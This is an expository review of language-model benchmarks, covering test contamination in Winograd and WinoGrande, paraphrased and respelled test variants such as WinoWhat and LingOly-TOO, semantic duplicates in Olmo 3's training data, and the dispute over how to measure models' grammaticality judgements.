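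It is less clear whether having test items in the training text raised scores. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that GPT-3's training text contained 132 Winograd schemas, though in a different format from the test. An automatic check flagged 45% of the test items as possibly contaminated, but GPT-3's score was only 2.6% lower on the rest. The difference may be small because a web page can quote the trophy sentence without explaining what "it" refers to. The comparison is also imperfect, because the flagged items may have been easier or harder than the others to begin with.

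### How WinoGrande removes statistical clues

Sakaguchi and his co-authors built WinoGrande to be much larger than the original test and harder to solve with word associations. Online workers wrote about 38,000 pairs of twin sentences, with a blank in place of the pronoun. Three other workers checked each question, and the researchers dropped questions that were ambiguous or whose answers could be guessed from the words around the blank.

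They then ran a filter called AFLITE on about 47,000 of the remaining questions:

1. Use RoBERTa to turn each question into a list of numbers.
2. Train 64 simple classifiers to predict the answer from these numbers, each on a different random sample of 10,000 questions.
3. Test the classifiers on questions outside their own samples, and remove up to 500 questions that at least 75% of them got right.
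4. Repeat until fewer than 500 questions qualify for removal.

The filtering left 12,282 questions. In one pair it removed, a monkey loved the balls but ignored the blocks because he found them "exciting" or "dull". A model can solve both by matching the positive word with "loved" and the negative one with "ignored". In a pair it kept, Robert woke up at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, so he had "less" or "more" time to get ready for school.

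RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered WinoGrande test, and people scored 94.0%. When RoBERTa saw only the words near the blank, it scored 50.0%, no better than guessing between the two answers, so the filtering seems to have removed the most obvious clues. *What's In My Big Data?* also found no WinoGrande test items in the four text collections.

However, AFLITE often removed one twin and kept the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that about a third of the remaining questions have no twin, while Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. The RoBERTa model that Elazar's team trained scored 78.3% on the validation set (the part of the benchmark with public answers) but 71.5% on the questions with a twin, so it must have got about 84% of the others right. Overall accuracy on WinoGrande thus depends partly on how many twins the filter separated.

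Some questions are also faulty. In one, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because the blank "were square", but the words "square tablecloths" already give away the answer.

### WinoWhat: the same questions in new words

Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (*WinoWhat*, 2025) paraphrased the 1,267 questions in the validation set so that the blank came last. The trophy sentence, for example, might become "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the item that is too large is the __". The researchers generated paraphrases with five language models, chose the best one for each question, and corrected 433 by hand. They left out 82 faulty questions and 22 doubtful ones. Three of the researchers then rated a sample of 100 paraphrases, and all three accepted 85.

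All ten models tested, from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and OPT families, did worse on the paraphrases, by 6 to 12 points. The table gives the results for four of them, split by the kind of knowledge a question requires.

| Original → paraphrase | Llama 2 70B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B | OPT 66B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 78% → 70% | 74% → 68% | 66% → 56% | 69% → 58% |
| Physical | 77% → 73% | 74% → 68% | 74% → 59% | 73% → 61% |
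| Social | 79% → 68% | 73% → 67% | 60% → 54% | 66% → 55% |
| Numerical | 79% → 69% | 75% → 62% | 69% → 51% | 68% → 57% |
| Spatial | 75% → 70% | 78% → 69% | 78% → 62% | 67% → 61% |
| Temporal | 79% → 74% | 74% → 71% | 67% → 54% | 66% → 57% |

These four models' scores drop for every kind of knowledge, so a gap in one area can't explain the overall result. Differences between the rows are less reliable because GPT-4o assigned the categories and agreed only moderately well with a researcher who labelled 100 questions (κ = 0.64), and because the numerical, spatial and temporal groups are much smaller than the other two.

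Gemma 2 27B scored oddly low on the original questions, below the much smaller Gemma 2 9B and almost 18 points below the 83.7% that Google reports for it. That gap is larger than any model's overall drop from paraphrasing. Google may have used a different method, such as putting the question in a prompt, but the Llama 2 scores are close to those Meta reports.

### Why memorized items don't explain the drop

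A model that had memorized the original questions would do worse on reworded ones. Gevers and colleagues tested this explanation with two more model families, Llama 1 and Pythia, whose training text is public. They found 22 of the validation questions in Llama 1's training data, RedPajama, all quoted in academic papers, and none in Pythia's, The Pile.

Llama 1 did not do significantly better on the 22 questions it had seen. With so few questions, the significance test could easily have missed a real effect. But even if Llama 1 answered all 22 from memory, that would add only 1.7 points to its score, too little to explain its largest version's drop from 77% to 67%. The largest Pythia model had seen none of the questions, and it still dropped from 63% to 52%.

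This search covered only exact copies, so it would have missed semantic duplicates, which pose the same problem in different words. But semantic duplicates should help a model with the paraphrases as well as the originals, so they are a less plausible explanation for the drop.

The researchers also paraphrased 100 sentences from the original Winograd test and 100 from WinoGrande's test set, whose answers are not public. Averaging their results for the ten models gives:

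| | Original | Paraphrase | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Winograd test (100 items) | 81.9% | 58.0% | −23.9 |
| WinoGrande test set (100 items) | 67.9% | 58.5% | −9.4 |
| WinoGrande validation set | 68.7% | 59.4% | −9.3 |

The models scored about 14 points higher on the old Winograd sentences than on WinoGrande with the original wording, but no higher with the paraphrases. The Winograd scores may have fallen further because the models were familiar with the published sentences, or because the paraphrases disrupted word associations. The loss of about nine points on the other two sets needs another explanation.

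### A change in the scoring as well as the wording

Gevers and colleagues conclude that WinoGrande overestimates the reasoning ability of language models, but they changed the scoring along with the sentences. They scored the original questions with Trinh and Le's partial score, which compares the probability of the same words after each noun. In the paraphrases nothing follows the blank, so they compared the probabilities of the two nouns themselves, which also depend on how common each noun is and how many tokens it has.

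Suppose a model's knowledge of containers makes "is too large" three times as probable after "the trophy" as after "the suitcase". The partial score then gives the right answer. Suppose the same knowledge also triples the odds of "trophy" over "suitcase" at the end of the paraphrase. If "suitcase" would otherwise be five times as likely there, it is still more likely by five to three, and the model gets the paraphrased item wrong.

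Trinh and Le's results show that the choice of score matters. Their LSTM did 2.6 points worse on unchanged sentences when the score included the noun's probability. That comparison is only suggestive, because their model had to score the noun before processing the deciding word, whereas the WinoWhat models had already processed the whole context.

The paraphrases also differ from the originals in that many are clefts and some, the researchers admit, sound less natural. If the original scores include the 104 questions left out of the paraphrased set, and those questions were unusually easy, they could account for at most another two or three points.

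Gevers and colleagues defend the new score as better because the partial score depends partly on how natural the rest of the sentence sounds. Their defence has merit, since a model that fully understood the sentence should favour "trophy" after "the item that is too large is the" strongly enough to outweigh any difference in word frequency. The low scores therefore suggest that the models' preferences are weak, but they don't show that the models lose their understanding when the wording changes, which is what the comparison seemed to test.

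The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the two causes. They plan a third set of sentences, with new wording but the blank still in the middle, so that the partial score can be used for both versions. Subtracting each noun's log probability in a neutral sentence would be a quicker check, much as Misra and Mahowald corrected for word frequency in "a beautiful five days". Comparing twin sentences would also help. If "suitcase" is the more common word, it has the same advantage in both twins, so changing "large" to "small" should still shift the odds towards it.

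### Stronger models

The largest model in these tests, Llama 2 70B, dates from 2023. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande in its original wording, and a model that strong might lose much less on the paraphrases. *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues, 2025) translates the test set into Estonian and adapts it to the local culture. The translation also gives models unfamiliar wording, but a model could score low just because its Estonian is poor.

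Some evidence from other tasks suggests that recent models are still sensitive to the form of a question. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy by 14.7 points when it reasoned before answering. The loss was largest on arithmetic word problems and smallest on yes-or-no reading questions. But typing errors can make a question harder for anyone to read, so this is only indirect evidence of how such a model would handle a well-written paraphrase.

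## Training data that resembles the test: Olmo 3 and disguised language puzzles

The search for WinoGrande questions in training text covered only exact copies. Two studies have tried to measure how much models benefit from looser kinds of familiarity with test items. One added reworded test items to models' training data, and the other disguised the test items so that models could no longer draw on what they already knew.

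### Exact and semantic duplicates

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) defines an exact duplicate as a training text that contains a test item word for word, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate poses the same problem in different words, or a more general version of it, so a model that has learned to solve the duplicate can also solve the test item.

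For example, MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programming exercises, includes a task to write a function that finds the volume of a sphere. The training data contained a line of code in another programming language that uses the same formula. The two texts share almost no words, but learning the training example gives a model most of what it needs to solve the test item.

Other cases are less clear. One MBPP item asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any part of a string. An exercise that the researchers' method counted as a duplicate asks for the part of a list with the largest sum. The same algorithm solves both, but the solver must first realise that each 0 can count as +1 and each 1 as −1. Of the MBPP duplicates that the researchers classified, 43% had the same algorithm but a different problem statement.

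### Searching the training data of Olmo 3

Few developers publish their training data, so the researchers used Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Their search had four steps:

1. Take a random 1% of the text from the first stages of training and all the data from the later stages, about 260 gigabytes in total.
2. Convert every piece of text and every test item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
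3. For each test item, select 100 candidates from the 0.1% of texts with the most similar embeddings in each of five datasets.
4. Ask Google's Gemini 3 Flash whether each candidate is a duplicate, and have the stronger Gemini 3 Pro recheck the pairs it accepts.

They found at least one semantic duplicate for every item in MBPP and for 76% of the items in CodeForces, a benchmark of harder problems from programming competitions.

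These figures could be too low, because the search covered only a fraction of the data and the first judge missed many real duplicates. They could also be too high, because a few wrong decisions can inflate the share of items with at least one duplicate. If a judge wrongly accepted 1% of unrelated candidates, independently of each other, then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% of items with 100 unrelated candidates would seem to have a duplicate. In a hand-labelled sample, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates, depending on their type, though the recheck should have caught some of these errors. For MBPP, about 40% of the closest matches were judged to be duplicates, far too many for such errors to explain. The CodeForces figure is less certain, because the search found only a few duplicates per problem.

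### Why filters miss them

Developers try to keep test items out of training data with decontamination filters, which remove training texts that overlap with a benchmark. Most search for shared strings. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 searched for 13-word sequences, and its filter for GPT-4 searched for 50-character strings.

Spiesberger and colleagues applied several such filters to the duplicates they had found. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates or 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates. Together, the filters removed 10.9% and 0.6%. The Olmo team had already filtered its data, which may have removed the duplicates that were easiest to catch, so the filters might remove a larger share from raw text. But a filter that looks for shared strings can't be expected to catch the sphere example.

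Exact copies can get through too. The researchers found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, word for word in the data for Olmo 3's last stage of training. (The Olmo team has since corrected this.)

### Training on duplicates of half a benchmark

To test whether duplicates raise scores, the researchers split each of three benchmarks in half and gave Olmo 3 extra training on duplicates of the items in one half. They then tested it on the original items from both halves and on a related benchmark.

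One of the three benchmarks was MuSR's set of murder mysteries, long stories in which the model must say which of two suspects is guilty. A program generates each story from a tree of facts about motive, means and opportunity, so the researchers could make a semantic duplicate by having a language model write a new story from the same tree. For MBPP they used new solutions to the same exercises, and for ZebraLogic they reworded the puzzles or changed them in other ways. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions used to train the model.

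In the table, "seen" items are those whose duplicates were in the extra training data. The semantic duplicates are retold stories for MuSR and paraphrases for ZebraLogic.

| | Before | Exact duplicates, seen / unseen | Semantic duplicates, seen / unseen | Similar texts that were not duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% / 87.3% | 85.8% / 86.2% | 68.6% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 39.2% / 36.2% | 22.9% |
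| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% | 55.1% / 53.6% | 48.8% |

After training on the retold stories, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves of MuSR, but only from 28.3% to 29.3% on TrueDetective, a related benchmark of detective stories. The researchers call this pattern shallow generalization. The model improves on new items from the same benchmark, so it hasn't only memorised answers, but it doesn't improve on other tests of the same ability.

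The other two benchmarks fit the pattern less well. Training on semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by almost 9 points. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems also raised the score on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks like a real improvement in programming.

### The control with similar texts

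Extra training on texts about similar subjects that were not duplicates of the test items gave no substantial gain, as the last column of the table shows. The researchers used the non-duplicate training texts whose embeddings were closest to the test items. They conclude that duplication matters and that similar subject matter isn't enough.

For MuSR, this control is weaker than it seems. The texts closest to the MuSR stories had an embedding similarity of only about 0.4, where the maximum is 1. When the researchers read those texts, they found nothing like a MuSR problem. The control therefore compared murder mysteries in the benchmark's own format with texts only loosely related to them.

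The gain was also no larger on seen items than on unseen ones, so it didn't depend on training on a duplicate of the item. The model may have learned how to solve this kind of mystery from good worked solutions. After a shorter round of training, accuracy was about 4 points lower when GPT-4.1 mini wrote the solutions instead of Claude Opus 4.5. A better control would use new mysteries from the same program, based on trees of facts that don't appear in the benchmark. If training on those helped as much, the gain would come from practice with the format.

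### A more realistic number of duplicates

In those experiments, the extra training consisted entirely of duplicates. To estimate a realistic rate, the researchers used the finding that about 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts were duplicates of a given MBPP item:

0.40 × 0.001 = 0.0004, or 4 texts in every 10,000

They then trained three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, or on the same set with 500 examples replaced by duplicates of 125 MuSR stories, four per story. The table gives accuracy on the other 125 stories after ten passes through the data.

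| | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates raised scores on unseen stories by 10 to 11 points. The result for Olmo is the least secure. After five passes, its versions with and without duplicates scored about the same, and part of the later gap arose because the version without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. Measured against 57.4%, the gain from duplicates is only 5 points.

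The rate is also only partly realistic. It comes from beginners' programming exercises, which are common in training text, whereas the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR stories. Every story in one half had four duplicates, so the duplicates made up 5% of the training examples.

The evidence that the gains don't transfer is weaker still. Olmo scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing would give about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement, though Qwen3 did improve slightly on it. The comparison for ZebraLogic was a set of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. The gains did transfer for MBPP, which had the most closely related comparison benchmark.

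### What this means for grammar tests built from templates

None of these benchmarks tests grammar, but the MuSR result suggests a risk for benchmarks that do. The pairs in a BLiMP paradigm share a template, so they are at least as alike as the murder mysteries. If a model had trained on some of the pairs, it could also do better on the rest of the paradigm, and leaving the copied pairs out of the score wouldn't remove that benefit. Renduchintala and Bhatia got gains by adding sentences built on BLiMP templates, which makes this more plausible.

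These results don't show that published BLiMP scores are too high, let alone by 10 points. Spiesberger and colleagues didn't search for grammar items, and the effect varied greatly even among their three benchmarks. Their models also learned from questions with worked solutions, whereas a BLiMP score comes from comparing the probabilities of two sentences.

Semantic duplicates are also hard to define for grammar. Every correct English sentence with a present-tense verb could help a model learn agreement, and the model is supposed to learn the rule from such sentences. They are a problem only if they repeat the template's pattern of words so often that the model can pick it without having learned the rule. Testing the rule with a different template would help to detect this, as it did when McCoy and colleagues left some HANS templates out of the added training data.

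### Puzzles about unfamiliar languages

Adding duplicates shows the effect familiarity can have, but not how much of an existing score depends on it. To measure this, researchers can remove the familiar cues from a test and see how far the score falls. Puzzles from linguistics olympiads, which are competitions for school students, suit this method well. Each puzzle gives some words or sentences in a language the contestants probably don't know, along with translations. The contestants have to work out the rules and translate new examples, which shouldn't require any prior knowledge of the language.

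LingOly is a benchmark of such puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025) reports that it has 1,133 questions from 90 puzzles, at five levels of difficulty. Its topics include word formation, sentence structure, sounds and number systems.

LingOly's weakness is that a language model may have learned something about a puzzle's language in training. In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed the example sentences from the puzzles so that nobody could solve them by reasoning. GPT-4o still translated "A doctor went to Wales" correctly into Welsh. It got about 7% of these unsolvable questions right, excluding those with answers that are easy to guess, such as single digits.

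LingOly-TOO is a new version of the benchmark designed to prevent this. It has 82 of the olympiad's puzzles, each in its original spelling and in up to six new spellings.

### How respelling works

Here is a made-up puzzle with real Turkish words. In the last column, "e" and "a" are swapped, and each consonant has become a different one ("l" becomes "z", "r" becomes "v" and so on).

| Meaning | Turkish | Respelled |
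|---|---|---|
| house / houses | ev / evler | ak / akzav |
| voice / voices | ses / sesler | lal / lalzav |
| horse / horses | at / atlar | es / eszev |
| floor / floors | kat / katlar | tes / teszev |
| goose / geese | kaz / ? | ter / ? |

In the Turkish column, the plural adds "l", the vowel of the noun and "r", so the answer is "kazlar". In the respelled column, it adds "z", the vowel of the noun and "v", so the answer is "terzev". The reasoning is the same, but a Turkish speaker could write "kazlar" without looking at the examples and would need them only for "terzev".

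Replacing letters at random would ruin many real puzzles. In one, the Turkish suffix for "without" has the vowel "i" after "e" or "i", "u" after "o" or "u", and so on. The two vowels in each pair sound similar, which helps solvers see the rule. A random respelling could split the pairs, so Khouja and colleagues allowed only whole pairs to change places. They wrote separate rules like this for every puzzle. They also left people's names unchanged, and any borrowed words that might help a solver. In a puzzle about Taa, for example, many contestants had got started by guessing that "bòkòsè" meant "box".

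The researchers also replaced the name of the language with "Language X" and removed other hints about where it is spoken. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample and confirmed that the same steps still led to the answers.

The disguise isn't perfect, because the translations are still there. A model that knows Turkish could in principle notice that the word for "house" has two letters and the word for "voice" begins and ends with the same letter, and use this to decipher the text. But that would also take a good deal of reasoning. In practice the disguise worked well on GPT-4o, whose score on the unsolvable questions fell from about 7% to 1%.

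### Scores with and without the disguise

An answer counts as correct only if it matches the official one exactly. The best models scored about 59% with the original spellings. With the new spellings, the best score was 48%, from GPT-5, which came out in August 2025.

Difficulty made a larger difference than the disguise. On the respelled puzzles, GPT-5 scored 81% at the easiest level and 31% at the hardest. Letting a model reason before answering also helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44% with reasoning and 30% without.

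How far scores fell also depended on the language. They dropped by 57 to 59 points on puzzles about Japanese, Finnish and Italian. On a few puzzles about less widely spoken languages, such as Navajo, some of the new spellings raised scores. The researchers used a language's number of speakers to estimate how well known it is. At the two hardest levels, scores fell significantly more on puzzles about languages with more speakers. The researchers suggest that when a model can't work out a puzzle, it can guess better if it knows the language.

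The number of speakers is a rough measure of how much text in a language a model was trained on. Somali has about 24 million speakers, several times as many as Finnish, but the web has far more Finnish text. An estimate of the amount of text in each language would be a better measure.

### Knowledge of the language or memory of the answers

Models may have done better on the original spellings because they knew the languages or because they had seen the puzzles and their answers, which are on the olympiad's website. To separate these explanations, Khouja and colleagues tested four models on five difficult puzzles from the 2025 competition that were not yet online.

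| | Original spelling | Respelled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 25% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 9% |
| o3-mini | 10% | 8% |

All four did worse on the respelled versions, although they couldn't have memorised the answers. The size of the drop is very uncertain with only five puzzles, but the drop suggests that memorised answers don't explain the whole gap on the main benchmark.

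### Whether strange spellings add a difficulty of their own

Tokenization could also explain the results so far. Tokens come from letter sequences that are common in ordinary text, so a model may read the Turkish plural ending "ler" as one token but split the respelled "zav" in a way that hides the ending. The respelled puzzle would then be harder even for a model that knew no Turkish.

Majmudar and Filatova (2026) point out in *Load-Bearing Context* that *UNVEILING* (2025) found that models solve more olympiad puzzles when the boundaries between the meaningful parts of words are marked.

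Khouja and colleagues tested the objection on Aya 23 35B, a multilingual model from Cohere. They either put dashes between letters in the puzzle's language or made every letter a separate token, so that the original and respelled versions would split into tokens the same way.

| | Normal tokens | Dashes between letters | One token per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original spelling | 8.7% | 5.1% | 5.3% |
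| Respelled | 5.0% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Gap in points | 3.7 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

Neither change improved the scores, and the researchers conclude that tokens alone don't explain the effect of respelling. But the gap shrank under both changes and almost disappeared with dashes, as one would expect if the objection were right. The experiment doesn't settle the question, because dashes could also have narrowed the gap by disguising familiar words, and because the model was wrong more than 90% of the time in every version, which left little room for a gap.

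The larger drop for widely spoken languages doesn't show which explanation is right either. Models have learned more about those languages, but their tokens also fit those languages better, so respelling should lower scores more there under both explanations.

The results from people are more useful, because people don't read in tokens. The researchers gave six of the easier puzzles to 172 adults who spoke only English, half of them in the original spelling and half respelled. The average score was 21.7% for the originals and 16.0% for the respelled versions, a difference of 5.7 points that is only just statistically significant, and not by every test the researchers used. If the difference is real, respelling makes a puzzle somewhat harder even for people who don't know the language, perhaps because the words look less natural.

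On the same six puzzles, models that reason before answering lost 5.8 points, about the same as people. Google Translate doesn't cover most of these languages, so the models probably knew little about them either. The comparison suggests that some of the 11-point gap on the whole benchmark comes from the strangeness of the new spellings. But we can't subtract 5.7 points from that gap and attribute the rest to knowledge, because the six puzzles were easier than most and many people scored close to zero.

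Most puzzles have many valid respellings, so researchers could separate the two explanations by choosing respellings that break into about as many tokens as the original words. All valid respellings hide the language equally well, so if the gap persisted with the chosen ones, odd tokens would be an unlikely cause. If the score instead depended mainly on the number of tokens, the objection would be largely right.

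### Removing a clue that the solver needs

Another way to detect prior knowledge is to make the puzzle unsolvable without changing its spelling. From each of 53 UK olympiad puzzles, Majmudar and Filatova deleted the example whose loss would affect the most questions. In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, only one example contains "hoti", the word for "is", and two questions depend on it. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one question needed a word that appeared in only one example.

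Three leading models were told to decline to answer if the information was insufficient. They rarely declined and often gave the right answer anyway. Since the puzzles date from 2010 to 2025 and most have long been public, the models may have remembered the answers or known the languages.

They may also have guessed well from the remaining examples. The method treats a word as lost if that exact form no longer appears, even if its parts still occur in other words. It also counts a word as necessary whether the solver has to understand it or produce it. A solver can often guess that an unknown word means "is" when translating into English, but could hardly invent "hoti" when translating into Pali. Separate scores for the two directions would show how much the models were guessing. Deleting the same example from a respelled puzzle would be a stronger test, because knowing Pali would then help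 little.

### Newer models on new puzzles

GPT-5's 48% is no longer the best that models can do on puzzles of this kind. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the five individual problems of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, which no model could have seen. Members of the official jury graded the models' answers by the same criteria as the human contestants' answers. Claude Opus 4.8 earned a score equivalent to a gold medal.

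That score can't be compared with a percentage on LingOly-TOO, because the jury gives points for explaining the rules as well as for correct answers. But it is good evidence that a strong model can work out the grammar of a language from a few examples, without having seen the puzzle.

Sánchez and colleagues also report that leading models may have known something about some of the languages, but that this didn't significantly help them. This seems to conflict with LingOly-TOO, where familiar languages gave models a clear advantage. But the olympiad problems used languages such as Komnzo and Yélî Dnye, which have very little text to learn from, and five problems are too few to detect a small benefit. A stronger model may also depend less on such knowledge because it can solve the puzzle without it. Testing Claude Opus 4.8 on LingOly-TOO's Japanese and Finnish puzzles, in both spellings, would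 show whether the advantage has shrunk.

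## Asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical

Changing only the question asked about a set of test sentences can change a model's score as much as respelling a puzzle does. The clearest example is a dispute that began in 2023, when three OpenAI models did little better than chance at judging whether English sentences were grammatical. Other researchers then compared the probabilities that two of those models assigned to matched sentences, and the scores were close to perfect.

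### The 2023 test

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, tested language models on eight phenomena, including the order of adjectives, words such as "ever" that usually need a negative, and centre embedding, where one clause sits inside another. Each phenomenon had five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences. They asked "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times for each sentence, which gave 800 answers per model.

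The models were text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, two versions of GPT-3, and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT. All three are out of date, so the results are weak evidence about current models, but they still show how a low score can arise.

Average accuracy was 57.2%, and 74.7% of all answers were "yes". Half the sentences were grammatical, so each model's accuracy and its share of "yes" answers determine how often it accepted each kind:

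"yes" to grammatical sentences = share of "yes" + accuracy − 50%

"yes" to ungrammatical sentences = share of "yes" − accuracy + 50%

| Model | Accuracy | "Yes" to grammatical | "Yes" to ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 59.0% | 69% | 51% |
| text-davinci-003 | 55.6% | 95% | 84% |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 82% | 68% |

The models did well above chance on the grammatical sentences and at or below chance on the ungrammatical ones. They beat chance on ungrammatical sentences for only one phenomenon, agreement when a distracting noun is nearby.

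The models' answers about the same sentence also varied. On average, about 1.8 of the ten answers differed from the model's more common answer. Keeping only the more common answer didn't help, because it raised the share of "yes" answers to 85%.

Eighty native speakers judged the same sentences, ten for each phenomenon. They did about as well as the models on grammatical sentences and far better on ungrammatical ones, and their answers became more stable with repetition. Dentella and colleagues conclude that the models are not sensitive to the grammatical violations.

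### Sensitivity and bias

Two different things can lower accuracy on yes-or-no questions. Sensitivity is how well a model distinguishes good sentences from bad ones. Bias is its tendency to give one answer whatever the sentence. These two invented models have the same accuracy:

| | "Yes" to good sentences | "Yes" to bad sentences | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 75% | (95 + 25) / 2 = 60% | 0.97 |
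| Model B | 60% | 40% | (60 + 60) / 2 = 60% | 0.51 |

The last column is a measure of sensitivity that psychologists call d′ ("d-prime"). It assumes that each sentence gives the model an impression of how good it is, and that the model answers "yes" when the impression is above some cutoff. The impressions vary from sentence to sentence along a bell curve, with one curve for good sentences and another, equally wide, for bad ones. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is d′:

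d′ = z(share of "yes" to good sentences) − z(share of "yes" to bad sentences)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For model A, d′ = 1.645 − 0.674 = 0.97. For model B, it is 0.253 − (−0.253) = 0.51. A d′ of 0 means the model's answers don't distinguish the two kinds of sentence.

Moving the cutoff changes the bias but not d′. If model A's cutoff were halfway between the two curves, the model would get about 69% right. Model B's cutoff is already there, so its score would stay at 60%.

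The same calculation for the real models gives a d′ of 0.47 for text-davinci-002, 0.64 for text-davinci-003 and 0.45 for ChatGPT. Text-davinci-003 has the lowest accuracy but the highest d′, although the differences are small. Dentella and colleagues computed d′ separately for each phenomenon and report a value of 0.63, with no significant difference between the models.

The bias therefore made the models look somewhat worse than they were, but it doesn't explain most of the failure. An unbiased model with a d′ of 0.63 would still get only 62% right. But a d′ above zero is evidence of some sensitivity, so the conclusion that the models had none is too strong.

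### The same materials, scored by probability

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, object that the question also tests whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means. For each of the 80 sentences, they wrote a second one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, then checked which of the two the model gave the higher probability.

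By this measure, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were at or near 100% on every phenomenon except centre embedding. The human participants had also done poorly on centre embedding, with an accuracy of 47.1%. The ungrammatical sentences of this type lack a verb, and readers often fail to notice. In "The key that the guard who the museum had hired was lost", for example, "the guard" has no verb.

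Hu and colleagues also found that people were more likely to accept a sentence if the model gave it a higher probability than its partner. The correlation between acceptance and the difference in surprisal was −0.74 for text-davinci-002 and −0.67 for text-davinci-003. These correlations are weaker evidence of human-like judgement than they seem, because if people and models merely agree on which sentences are grammatical, the points form two clusters, which can produce a strong correlation on their own. Separate correlations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences would show whether the models also match the finer differences in human judgements.

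The 2023 study had worded the task differently for people, who pressed C for correct or N for not correct. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the same instruction, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002. But text-davinci-003 stayed near chance, which confirms that bias wasn't its main problem. Two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, got more answers right than people did.

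The human scores also depend on the answer key. The key lists "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of participants accepted sentences of this kind. Some also accepted every sentence in the pronoun set, where the supposed mistake was using "themselves" for one person. Dentella and colleagues attribute the human errors to limited variation between speakers and to lapses caused by things like tiredness. Hu and colleagues attribute more of the errors to variation. That is plausible for these sentences, since lapses would be spread across the whole test.

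Millière, who reviewed the exchange from outside, concludes that the comparison of probabilities strongly qualifies the negative results of 2023.

### The objection that people don't need pairs

The original team rejected the new method. In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) point out that people judged one sentence at a time, whereas the models only had to rank two. They also note that fewer than half of the sentences in the new test came from the old one.

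If probability reflects grammaticality, they argue, a surprisal threshold should separate good sentences from bad ones. The best threshold they found in the published data classified only 60% of sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003. Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, repeated the analysis with 13 other models, on these sentences and on BLiMP. The best thresholds were right 55% to 61% of the time. In their view, a model that needs a comparison to recognize a bad sentence already differs from people, who don't need one.

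Judging pairs is easier than judging single sentences, even when sensitivity is the same. If a model compares two unrelated sentences, one good and one bad, and picks the one that seems better, its expected accuracy is the share of a standard normal distribution below d′/√2. For a d′ of 0.63, that is 67%, compared with 62% for single sentences. This gain is far too small to explain scores near 100%. The rest must come from using the model's probabilities instead of its answers, from matching the two sentences closely, or from both.

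Leivada and her co-authors also object that the models might prefer the grammatical sentences because such sentences are more common in their training text. This is possible for these 80 sentences, but rare words have only a small effect on overall BLiMP accuracy, which suggests that familiarity is not the usual explanation.

The other concerns how answers were coded. One model replied "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" when it should have answered C or N, and Hu and colleagues counted the reply as a correct C. Leivada and colleagues recoded all such replies as wrong and again found that people beat the two older models. The recoding corrects little, because Hu and colleagues had already reported that both models were near chance on this task.

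### Why probability also depends on the message

The threshold argument depends on the assumption that grammatical sentences should be more probable than ungrammatical ones in general. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu and colleagues explain why even a model with perfect grammar wouldn't meet this standard.

They treat writing as two steps. The writer first chooses a message, and then either puts it into words correctly or makes a slip. The probability of a sentence is the total over all the ways it could have come about:

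P(sentence) = sum over messages of P(message) × [P(no slip) × P(sentence | message, no slip) + P(slip) × P(sentence | message, slip)]

For a grammatical sentence, nearly all of this total normally comes from one message, the one that the sentence correctly expresses. An ungrammatical sentence can only come from a slip, most likely in expressing a message whose correct wording is very similar. If slips are rare and about equally likely for every message, the formula reduces to

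log P(grammatical sentence) ≈ log P(message)

log P(ungrammatical sentence) ≈ log P(message) + log P(slip) + constant

Subtracting the log probability of one sentence in a well-matched pair from that of the other cancels the effect of their shared message, so the difference depends only on the grammatical error. This doesn't work for unrelated sentences, because their messages differ and the effects don't cancel.

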